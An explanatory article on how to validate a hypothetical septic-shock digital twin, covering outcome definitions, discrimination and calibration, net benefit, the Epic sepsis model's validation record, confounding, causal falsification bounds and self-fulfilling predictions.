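A manufacturer can check the septic shock twin's forecasts against the bedside monitor. In a sound test, the developers first define the event and the time horizon and keep some patients out of development. They then try the finished model on patients from a later period and at another hospital before calculating any scores.

### Fixing the event and the test patients

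"Pressure below 65 mmHg within an hour" needs a more precise definition before it can be tested, because the reading from an arterial line can drop for a few seconds when a nurse flushes the line or takes blood from it. A workable definition might require the pressure to stay below 65 mmHg for five minutes, starting within 60 minutes of the forecast. It would also exclude patients whose pressure is already below 65 when the forecast is made, since the event has already happened.

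A model's measured performance can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model's predictions for 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of visits with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the area under the curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Developers who choose a definition after seeing such results can choose the one that gives their model the highest score.

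Next, the developers have to split the data by patient, so that no patient's data is used both to build the model and to test it. If one patient's 14:00 forecast goes into the development data and the 14:15 forecast into the test data, the model is tested on almost the same numbers it was built on, and its score will be too good.

An *internal validation* tests a model on set-aside patients from the same hospital and period, while an *external validation* uses patients from a different place, period or setting. Models often score lower in external validation. *Augmenting Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Adults With Medication Data* describes models that predict death in intensive care, though they are not digital twins. Every model did worse on 4,878 patients from a separate period than in its first test. The model that ranked patients most consistently still had an area under the curve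 of 0.78, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated.

Developers must not change a model during external validation. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features* reports such a test for a model that predicts whether a septic shock patient's circulation will stabilise soon after vessel-tightening drugs start. The researchers built the model on MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital, and tested it on eICU, which pools records from many US hospitals, without retraining it or changing the alert threshold. A twin may still update its estimate of each test patient, but its equations and updating rule have to stay fixed.

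*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies included external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside the data used to develop it. Most of the studies relied on the MIMIC and eICU databases, so good results in several studies may come from largely the same patients.

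### Discrimination and calibration

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The area under the curve, in full the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures it:

AUROC = (correctly ranked pairs + half the tied pairs) / (windows with an event × windows without)

A *window* is the hour after a forecast. Suppose the pressure dropped in 100 of 1,000 windows. Pairing each of those 100 with each of the other 900 makes 90,000 pairs. If the twin gave the higher risk to the window with the drop in 76,500 of these pairs, its AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

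The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would wrongly put every patient's risk at 1% or less, but the AUROC would not change. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show by itself that a model is useful.

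*Calibration* is whether events predicted at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The simplest check compares totals:

O:E ratio = observed events / sum of the predicted probabilities

If the forecasts for the 1,000 windows add up to 80 expected drops and 100 occur, the ratio of observed to expected drops is 1.25, so the twin underestimates the risk. A model can distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients well and still predict too few cases. In 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but its ratio was 1.23, meaning 23% more cancers than it predicted.

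A good total can hide errors that cancel out, with high risks set too high and low risks too low. The *calibration slope* b detects this. Statisticians estimate it by fitting

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the forecast and q is the frequency that actually follows. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a of zero, patients with a 90% forecast have a drop 75% of the time, and patients with a 10% forecast 25% of the time. To check the overall level, statisticians fix b at 1 and estimate a alone, which should then be close to zero.

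Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of predicted against observed risk, with confidence intervals, to any single number, because a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another. A hospital can draw separate plots for different patient groups. It can also correct poor calibration by refitting a and b on its own patients, but this doesn't change how well the model ranks patients by risk.

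The *Brier score* combines the two properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A model that uses no information about the individual patient and gives every window the average risk of 10% would score 0.09. A twin that scores 0.07 has 22% less error than that model.

### Prediction intervals

The twin may also predict the pressure itself, say 67 mmHg with a 90% prediction interval of 58 to 76. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that land inside their intervals:

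coverage = outcomes inside their intervals / all outcomes

Suppose the developers check one 90% interval for each of 100 patients, and 78 contain the pressure that followed. Coverage is 78%, so the twin is overconfident. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with true 90% intervals the count would usually fall between about 87 and 93. A nurse who trusts the display expects the pressure to fall outside the interval one time in ten, but it does so more than one time in five.

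Whether the 22 misses fell above or below the predicted interval also matters. If most of the pressures were below the lower limit, the twin's forecasts made patients look safer than they were. Reports should also give the width of the intervals, because a range of 40 to 110 mmHg would cover nearly every patient but be too wide to be useful.

### What the alerts are worth

Staff will not study every forecast, so the hospital sets a threshold above which the twin alerts them. *Sensitivity* is the share of pressure drops that get an alert, and *specificity* is the share of windows without a drop that get none. The table shows a twin with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity in two invented hospitals that differ only in how often pressure drops occur.

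| Per 1,000 windows | Hospital A: 100 with a drop | Hospital B: 20 with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 135 | 147 |
| Missed drops | 20 | 4 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 37% | 10% |
| Net benefit of using the alerts | 0.046 | −0.021 |
| Net benefit of checking everyone | −0.125 | −0.225 |
| Net benefit of extra checks for nobody | 0 | 0 |

The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right. It is 80/215 (37%) in Hospital A and 16/163 (10%) in Hospital B, although sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Accuracy would be misleading here, since a program that never raised an alert in Hospital B would be right 98% of the time.

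*Net benefit* weighs useful alerts against wasted ones:

net benefit = true alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of windows and t is the threshold, the lowest risk at which staff think an early check is worthwhile. At a threshold of 20%, they accept four unnecessary checks for each useful one, so a false alert counts a quarter (0.2/0.8) as much as a true one. In Hospital A that gives 0.080 − 0.135 × 0.25 = 0.046, equivalent to 46 useful checks per 1,000 windows with no unnecessary ones. Checking everyone gives 0.100 − 0.900 × 0.25 = −0.125.

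In Hospital B the net benefit is negative, so at this threshold staff would do better to ignore the twin. This is because the forecasts that triggered alerts were too high. Each put the chance of a drop at 20% or more, but a drop followed only 10% of the alerts, so on average the forecasts were at least double the actual rate. Hospital B should recalibrate the twin before trying it again.

Clinicians can disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually plot a *decision curve*, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues want the range to be based on medical judgement about the harms of a missed event and a needless intervention. They advise against picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because that treats the two harms as equal. Net benefit assumes that an early check does some good, which only a study of patients' outcomes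 can confirm.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model, which is ordinary software rather than a digital twin, is the best-known example of a hospital prediction model failing outside testing. Epic, a US supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk of developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but University of Michigan researchers tested the model on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published a figure of 0.63 in 2021. According to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

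Much of the gap comes from how Epic defined sepsis. It identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and the Michigan team excluded scores calculated after they had already done so. The septic shock twin could have the same problem if its developers dated a pressure drop to when a nurse raised the noradrenaline, because it would learn to predict the nurse's action.

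Those results are now out of date because Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of learned model, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The second version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

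The new version is clearly better, but its performance still varied between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Clinicians were also already seeing the alerts, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was.

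Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, by hiding the scores from clinicians. The second version had an AUROC of 0.89 when tested against the definition the hospitals had used to train it. However, its calibration was relatively poor, and no more than half of its alerts were right at any threshold. It gave a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alerts do little harm.

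Their results by location are directly relevant to the septic shock twin. For predicting sepsis onset within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients are easier to rank by risk in emergency departments, which see everything from sprained ankles to organ failure. In intensive care nearly everyone is gravely ill, and the twin would have to rank patients who all have septic shock.

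TechTarget reports that a pooled analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, a New York health system, put the Epic sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. The analysis covered studies up to August 2025, when few had examined the model's second version, so the figure probably describes mainly the first. It is still relevant because, as Wong and colleagues note, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second. A hospital needs to know which version a published result describes and whether anyone had tuned the model locally.

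### Repeated forecasts on the same patient

Epic's model scores each patient every 15 minutes, as often as the septic shock twin does. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much this repeated scoring complicates testing. They evaluated the same scores from the untuned second version of Epic's model in two ways, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston.

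The researchers first used one score per stay, as many clinical studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. Then, at each hour of the stay, they took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

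Results look better under the first method partly because the researcher selects the score already knowing when sepsis began, which a nurse reading the screen does not know. The gap was smaller for Dutta and colleagues, who found 0.89 per visit and 0.84 per prediction with a locally trained model. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour after admission, so their model's results probably gained little from the simple fact that sepsis mostly begins early. A twin's manufacturer should still report results per forecast, because staff will see the forecasts one at a time.

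Overlapping forecast windows can also count the same event more than once. A pressure drop at 14:50 falls within the hour after the forecasts of 14:00, 14:15, 14:30 and 14:45. If the developers count every forecast, 100 windows with a drop may represent only 25 drops, perhaps in a dozen patients.

Windows from one patient also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number from different patients. A standard approximation puts the effective number at n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of windows per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With 1,000 windows from ten patients and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 48. Confidence intervals that ignore this correlation will be far too narrow. Dutta and colleagues accounted for it by resampling whole hospital visits instead of single predictions when they estimated uncertainty,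 and a twin's developers can do the same.

### A good cohort result and a bad forecast for one patient

Suppose the twin forecasts a blood pressure of 70 mmHg for each of two patients, and their actual pressures turn out to be 60 and 80. The average forecast equals the average measured pressure, but each forecast is wrong by 10 mmHg, and the first patient needed help.

Some published validations of twins cannot show whether each twin matches its own patient. *Exploring innovative G-CSF schedules in AML cytarabine-based consolidation* uses twins of 65 leukaemia patients to study how white blood cells recover after chemotherapy. To support the model, it cites a finding that the spread of recovery times among the twins did not differ significantly from that in larger groups of patients. But that spread would be the same if the twins were matched to the wrong patients. The paper also cites more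 relevant evidence, from work in which the twins reproduced individual patients' results.

For the septic shock twin, developers can calculate the error for each patient and report how many patients had a large error. An average error of 4 mmHg could mean that every patient's error is between 3 and 5, or that it is 2 for most patients and 15 for a few, which is much less reassuring.

*From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins*, a 2026 proposal for validating twins, would anchor each patient's predictions in real-world population data on how often events occur and how patients are usually treated. This would help most in the first hours after admission, when the twin has little data on the patient.

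### Simple rules and missing measurements

A forecast of 4 mmHg average error sounds impressive until someone compares it with guessing that nothing will change. If the pressure at 14:00 is 71, the simplest rule predicts 71 at 15:00. Over an hour this *last-value* rule often does well, because staff are working to keep the pressure steady. The comparison is a single line:

skill = 1 − (twin's average error / rule's average error)

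If the rule's error is 4.2 mmHg and the twin's is 4.0, the skill is 5%, and the hospital would gain very little from buying the more complicated model. The alerts should also be compared with a simple method, such as an alarm that sounds whenever the current pressure is below 70 mmHg. The developers can set both to produce the same number of false alerts and see which catches more drops.

Whether a measurement was taken can also be informative. Doctors tend to order a lactate test, which can reveal that tissues are short of oxygen, when they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn to detect that worry from the order alone. When Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for the definition used in training. Stopping at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic caused no similar drop. A twin that relied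 on lactate orders could fail at a hospital where a protocol requires the test every two hours for everyone, because an order would no longer indicate that a doctor was worried.

Missing data can also remove patients from the test. Epic's second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The results therefore leave out patients who deteriorate on arrival.

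Vallée recommends testing how a twin performs when readings are missing. Developers can do part of this by deleting readings at random from old records, but staff skip measurements for particular reasons, so developers also need data from hospitals with different routines.

### How far patient twins have been through this

There is far less evidence on patient twins than on Epic's model. *ICare-DT* (2026), which proposes a twin for intensive-care patients that updates every hour without retraining, reports that two of the 149 studies reviewed by Tudor and colleagues mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. *Technologies, Clinical Applications, and Implementation Barriers of Digital Twins in Precision Cardiology* (Sarani Rad, Bitaraf and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of heart twins and named limited external validation among the main barriers to using them.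 Eight of the 42 studies reported more accurate or faster diagnosis.

Newer work tests forecasts more thoroughly. *TWICE (2026)*, another research twin for intensive care, simulates many possible futures for a patient. Its developers measured how often the real value fell within the central 50% and 90% of those futures after 6, 12 and 24 hours, for mean arterial pressure, lactate and five other measurements. They also plotted decision curves. To illustrate the twin's behaviour, they chose eight patient stays at random before reading any output, which prevents the common practice of showing only the patients for whom a model worked.

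Even good results from such a twin would not show whether the septic shock twin's forecasts are accurate. The shortest of those horizons is six hours, while the septic shock twin forecasts one hour ahead. *TWICE* also represents values as tenths of their range instead of exact figures, and if a tenth runs from 62 to 67 mmHg, clinicians cannot tell from it whether the patient's blood pressure will fall below 65.

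### Checklists for reports and for bias

TRIPOD+AI, a checklist published in 2024, helps hospitals read validation studies. It lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether the model uses traditional statistics or machine learning. Its 27 items include the source of the data, the definition of the outcome, the handling of missing values and the model's performance. The studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues both followed it, so readers can find out that one excluded patients without a blood count and the other hid the scores.

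PROBAST, the second checklist, is for judging whether the study's design could have distorted the result. A 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, extends it to machine learning and assesses the development of a model separately from its evaluation. The original has four parts, and for the septic shock twin a reviewer might ask:

- **Participants:** Did the researchers leave out patients whose arterial line failed, who may have been the sickest?
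- **Predictors:** Did every input exist at the time of the forecast, or did some laboratory results arrive later?
- **Outcome:** Did the same rule identify a pressure drop in every patient, whatever the twin had forecast?
- **Analysis:** Did the researchers treat 1,000 overlapping windows as 1,000 separate patients?

A study can report every TRIPOD+AI item and still have a biased design, since full reporting only makes the bias easier to find. Both checklists are for prediction models in general, so a hospital considering a twin should also ask to see the error for each patient, how often the prediction intervals contained the observed value at the horizon it will use, and a comparison with a forecast that repeats the patient's last measured value.

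## Testing predictions about treatments that were not given

An accurate forecast is weak evidence that a what-if prediction is right, because staff never see how the same patient would have done on the other treatment.

Doctors tend to give more noradrenaline to sicker patients, so comparing patients who got fluid with patients who got noradrenaline is not enough to test a prediction about the treatment a patient did not get. Statisticians call it *confounding* when something, here the severity of the illness, affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

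*Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that simulate how patients change over time. It treats forecasting, simulating a treatment and comparing treatments as separate abilities that need separate evidence. Only 14 studies met its strict definition of such a model, and most research in the field used past records, covered a single task or had not reached patients.

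### How a twin could learn that noradrenaline harms

Suppose a twin learns from the records of 1,000 patients with septic shock. The invented figures below show how many had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg within an hour of treatment.

| | Got fluid | Got more noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|
| Milder shock | 80 of 400 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Severe shock | 60 of 100 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
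| All patients | 140 of 500 (28%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |

Noradrenaline worked better in both severity groups, but it looks worse overall because most of the patients who got it had severe shock. A twin without data on severity would learn the overall rates in the bottom row and recommend fluid. It would also pass a calibration test, because about 34% of similar patients given noradrenaline would have a pressure drop, as the twin predicted.

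If the records include severity, developers can correct the comparison by applying each group's rates to all 1,000 patients. The estimate would then be 400 drops (40%) if everyone received fluid and 250 (25%) if everyone received noradrenaline. The correction fails if doctors judged severity by something nobody recorded, such as how grey the patient looked.

Real records of noradrenaline use raise the same difficulty. *Norepinephrine Administration Is Associated with Higher Mortality*, a 2018 analysis of patients with septic shock who needed dialysis, found that those given noradrenaline died more often within 90 days than those given other drugs that support the circulation. The link grew stronger with the dose and remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients. The drug might be worse for these patients, or the adjustment might not have fully accounted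 for how ill they were. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, cautions that very high doses may only be a marker of extremely severe shock.

Whether norepinephrine looks beneficial can depend on the comparison. *Early versus delayed administration of norepinephrine in patients with septic shock* found better survival among patients who received the drug early, but the researchers could not establish why others received it later.

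Adding more information to a model does not always help. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on more than 400,000 people. The model estimates an 11% risk over five years for one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, but changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 8%. Stopping the medication would not protect her. The estimate probably falls because people with a history of high blood pressure were more likely to take the medication, and the model did not include that history.

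Developers can also adjust for too many variables. If the septic shock twin adjusted for blood pressure ten minutes after a dose change, its estimate would leave out much of noradrenaline's benefit, because the drug works by raising blood pressure.

Leaving treatment out of a model altogether causes a different error. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively. Sending them home because of the low predicted risk would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

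### Why records can refute a twin but not certify it

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a twin as correct if, for any starting condition and any sequence of treatments, it simulates the same outcomes at the same frequencies as real patients would experience. A correct twin need not predict every patient's outcome, because chance affects real patients too.

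Cornish and colleagues show that records alone cannot prove a twin correct if some patients received a different treatment. Imagine two groups of patients with identical records. In one group, everyone who got noradrenaline would also have done well on fluid, and in the other they would all have done badly. A twin that is right about fluid for one group is wrong for the other, and even unlimited records would not show which group the patients belonged to. Statisticians have long known this result, but Cornish and colleagues say it is less familiar to people who work on digital twins.

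Developers usually deal with this problem by assuming *no unmeasured confounding*, which means that, apart from chance, doctors chose treatments using only information in the records. Developers could then correct for severity as in the table. But the records cannot confirm the assumption, because it is about information they do not contain.

*Causal falsification* avoids the assumption by looking for predictions that would be wrong whatever the missing outcomes were. It can prove that a twin is wrong, but a twin that passes may still be wrong.

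### Deriving the bounds

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients got fluid and 180 of them recovered, meaning here that their pressure stayed at 65 mmHg or above for the next hour. The twin predicts how many would have recovered if all 1,000 had received fluid. That rate has a known part and an unknown part:

recovery rate if everyone got fluid = p × r + (1 − p) × u

Here p is the share of patients who got fluid (0.3), r is the recovery rate among them (0.6), and u is the rate at which the other 700 would have recovered with fluid. Nobody can observe u, but it must lie between 0 and 1. If none of the 700 would have recovered, the recovery rate with fluid for all 1,000 patients is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. If all of them would have, it is 18% + 70%, or 88%.

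A twin that predicts 92% is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing fluid. A prediction of 80% could be correct, but only if 620 of the other 700 patients (89%) would have recovered with fluid, compared with 60% of those who actually got it. That seems unlikely if the others were sicker, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how the two groups differed.

| | 300 of 1,000 got fluid | 900 of 1,000 got fluid |
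|---|---|---|
| Recovered after fluid | 180 (60%) | 540 (60%) |
| Lowest possible rate if all got fluid | 18% | 54% |
| Highest possible rate if all got fluid | 88% | 64% |
| Twin predicts 80% | Not refuted | Refuted |

The width of the range equals the share of patients who did not get the treatment, so the bounds are most useful for common treatments. The econometrician Charles Manski published this type of bound in 1990.

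With real data, the bounds also have sampling error. For 1,000 patients, a standard approximation raises the upper limit from 88% to about 90%, so the records still refute a prediction of 92%. The more cautious method that Cornish and colleagues used for their main results raises the limit to about 92.3%, just above the prediction, so the records would not refute it.

The bounds cannot show which of two treatments is better. Suppose the other 700 patients got noradrenaline and 490 recovered. If everyone had received noradrenaline, between 49% and 79% would have recovered. The recovery rate with noradrenaline could be anywhere from 39 percentage points lower to 61 points higher than with fluid. With two treatments, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero. A hospital can use the bounds to catch a wrong prediction for either treatment, but not to confirm the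 twin's choice between them.

Predictions over several hours are harder to test. If 70% of patients get a given treatment each hour, and each hour's choice is independent of the last, only 24% get it for all four of the first four hours, which leaves a range 76 percentage points wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by grouping patients by their readings during treatment as well as at the start. For example, most patients whose pressure stays low after the first hour may get the same next treatment.

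Once a patient's treatment departs from the sequence under test, nobody knows what later readings the sequence would have produced. Cornish and colleagues therefore group such patients by their readings up to that point. They prove that the resulting bounds hold and that nobody can narrow them without extra assumptions.

The method developed by Cornish and colleagues tests a twin's predictions for groups of patients, such as men over 70 whose blood pressure was below the median. For patients who share an exact set of continuous readings during treatment, they prove in a simplified case that the records give no useful bounds, and they expect the same to hold more generally. The method therefore cannot test advice for one particular patient, which is a twin's main selling point.

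### Testing a physiology simulator

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Pulse's earlier assessment had relied on published values and expert opinion. They gave Pulse seven facts about each patient, such as age, weight and heart rate, and then ran it without further updates, so they did not test a twin that is repeatedly refitted to the patient.

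The comparison data came from 11,677 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston intensive-care database. The researchers sorted each hour's treatment during the first four hours of intensive care into one of 25 combinations of fluid and drugs that tighten blood vessels. They used 583 patients to choose which predictions to test and the rest for the tests. For each group of patients, they checked whether Pulse's average prediction lay above or below the possible range.

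Pulse failed 85 of 1,442 such checks after a correction for the number of tests. The failures were in nine measurements, mainly of blood chemistry. Pulse failed 24 of 94 checks on chloride, 21 of 94 on sodium and 10 of 86 on skin temperature. The errors on each measurement were in a consistent direction. For example, Pulse predicted too little chloride and too much sodium, so its developers can see what to fix. Pulse starts blood chemistry at default values rather than the patient's own, which may explain some of these errors.

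None of the 92 checks on mean arterial pressure refuted Pulse. This is weak support for using it in septic shock, because the range a check allows can be too wide to expose an error. When the researchers used a less cautious statistical method, total refutations rose to 281, including three for mean arterial pressure.

The same study shows why simply comparing predictions with patient records can mislead. Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate matched the recorded values more closely in an example where the bounds refuted them than in one where the bounds did not. In the second example, Pulse could still have been right despite the worse match, because the records covered only patients whom doctors had chosen to treat that way.

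The method assumes that future patients and their care resemble those in the records, so a hospital with different patients would need to repeat the tests on its own data.

### Whether physiology solves the problem

Developers of mechanistic models can reply that their equations come from physiology, not from patterns in past treatment. A twin built this way will not predict that noradrenaline lowers blood pressure just because sicker patients receive it. This is a good argument for trusting the predicted direction of a short-term effect, but a weaker one for trusting its predicted size in a particular patient, because the twin still has to estimate the size from that patient's data.

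Suppose a nurse raises the noradrenaline dose at 14:00 because the patient looks worse, and blood pressure falls from 68 to 66 mmHg by 14:15. Without the higher dose, it would have fallen to 60. If the twin's equations do not account for the worsening infection, updating it with these readings will reintroduce confounding by making noradrenaline appear barely effective in this patient, and the twin may start to favour fluid.

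Cornish and colleagues also point out that a twin can model the effects of every treatment correctly and still make poor predictions for patients whose earlier treatment was chosen by clinicians who had information the twin lacked. For example, a nurse's decision to raise a dose is evidence that the patient was getting worse, but a twin that treats the new dose only as an input to its equations doesn't use that evidence.

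The mechanistic reply fully succeeds in one case, when the recorded readings and treatments completely determine what happens next, because there is then no unmeasured confounding. Cornish and colleagues think this may be a reasonable assumption for some physics and engineering problems. But in septic shock, much of what determines the next hour, including how the infection is progressing, is not on the monitor.

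Vallée writes that a twin shows what "would happen if the modeled structure were correct". The Pulse results illustrate that a model built on physiology can have the wrong structure or starting values. Developers of a mechanistic twin therefore need evidence that the predicted difference between the effects of fluid and noradrenaline is real.

### Other evidence for what-if predictions

Random allocation gives the most direct evidence because chance, not the doctor's judgement, decides which treatment each patient gets. Developers could run the twin on patients from a past randomised trial and select 200 for whom it predicted a 40% risk of a pressure drop with fluid and a 10% risk with noradrenaline. If 100 of them had been allocated to each treatment, about 40 in the fluid group and 10 in the noradrenaline group should have had a pressure drop. If the numbers were 26 and 24, the twin's average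 forecast of 25% would be exactly right, but it would have greatly overestimated the benefit of noradrenaline over fluid, and its advice on choosing between them would be no use for these patients.

Few trials are suitable for testing these predictions. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials often have strict entry criteria and too few patients for individual predictions. The CLOVERS trial compared whole strategies for giving fluid and drugs, so its results do not isolate the effect of one bag of fluid at a given moment.

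When there is no suitable trial, researchers can try to imitate one using patient records, a method called *trial emulation*. They specify who would have been eligible, which treatments they are comparing and when follow-up starts, then adjust for recorded differences between the groups. The starting time matters. If researchers define the treated group as everyone who eventually got a second drug, patients who died before they could receive it are all counted in the other group, and the drug looks better than it is.

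*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, a 2026 analysis of two intensive-care databases, compared noradrenaline alone with noradrenaline plus adrenaline from a defined starting time. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths overall. Among patients on lower doses of noradrenaline, the estimated death rate was lower with both drugs than with noradrenaline alone, by about 11 percentage points in one database and 14 in the other, though the second estimate was very uncertain. The researchers described this as a hypothesis for further study.

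Agreement between two databases is encouraging, but doctors at different hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs, which would bias both results in the same direction. *Angiotensin II, conventional vasopressor therapy, and mortality in shock*, a 2025 analysis of another drug, states that this type of adjustment is limited by the variables the researchers choose.

In intensive care, staff can sometimes test a treatment briefly on the patient. Raising a patient's legs moves some of their own blood towards the heart, and lowering them reverses the effect. If the twin predicts a strong response to fluid but the heart pumps no more blood with the legs raised, staff have a reason to doubt the prediction. They could similarly test a small change in the noradrenaline dose. These tests avoid comparing different patients, but they show the response over minutes, not an hour, and the patient's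 condition may change between tests. They also cannot show whether the treatment improves survival.

Developers can also test a twin using data from periods when treatment habits changed. In 2011, US hospitals ran short of noradrenaline. Infection Control Today's *Shortage of Drug to Treat Low Blood Pressure from Septic Shock* reports that in the affected hospitals, noradrenaline use fell from 77% of patients with septic shock to a low of 56%. The death rate was 39.6% during shortage periods and 35.9% in normal ones. A twin that had learned that noradrenaline harms patients would have predicted fewer deaths during the shortage, so the higher death rate would have been evidence against its prediction.

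This still does not prove that the shortage caused the deaths, because other aspects of care may have changed in the same months. According to an editorial summarised in the NHS's *Association Between US Norepinephrine Shortage and Mortality Among Patients With Septic Shock*, the effect also depends on which drugs doctors used instead, so a twin's developers would have to predict those choices too.

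### When a prediction changes the outcome

Once staff act on a twin's predictions, even its forecasts become harder to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a navigation app can send so many drivers down the fastest road that it is no longer the fastest.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a warning of low blood pressure in sepsis could look wrong because staff acted on it. For example, if a twin gives 100 patients a 60% risk each, staff treat them early, and only 20 have a pressure drop, the forecasts look three times too high, although early treatment may have prevented 40 drops.

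Retraining on the new data could make matters worse. The twin would predict a 20% risk for such patients, staff would stop giving them early treatment, and the drops would return. Each update would reflect how staff responded to the previous one, and would change their behaviour again.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers its artificial lung machine only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get it and dies. When the developers retrain the model on such cases, its estimate for similar patients falls to zero, even if the machine has since improved.

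The problem is especially serious when doctors judge that further treatment is futile. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, point out that withdrawing treatment after such a judgement raises the death rate for the illness, and that AI trained on the results could reinforce the judgement. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even when acting on it changes only how the outcome comes about, as when the patient would have died anyway. Doctors who withdraw treatment lose the chance to learn whether they were right.

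A prediction model can harm patients and still score well on standard accuracy measures. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer. The hospital uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited. These patients now die sooner, which fits the model's prediction of short survival and raises its AUROC.

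Their mathematical analysis also shows that if a model is well calibrated on past records and stays well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not improved those choices. Either the treatments stayed the same or the changes made no difference to the outcome. The proof assumes that one yes-or-no feature describes each patient and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Treatment in intensive care is more varied, so the result is not an exact rule for hospitals.

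A rise or fall in AUROC is equally ambiguous. In the simplified setting, if staff used to treat nobody early and now treat patients whom the twin puts at high risk, a fall in AUROC means that patients benefited and a rise means that they were harmed. If staff used to treat everyone early and now treat only the high-risk patients, the reverse is true.

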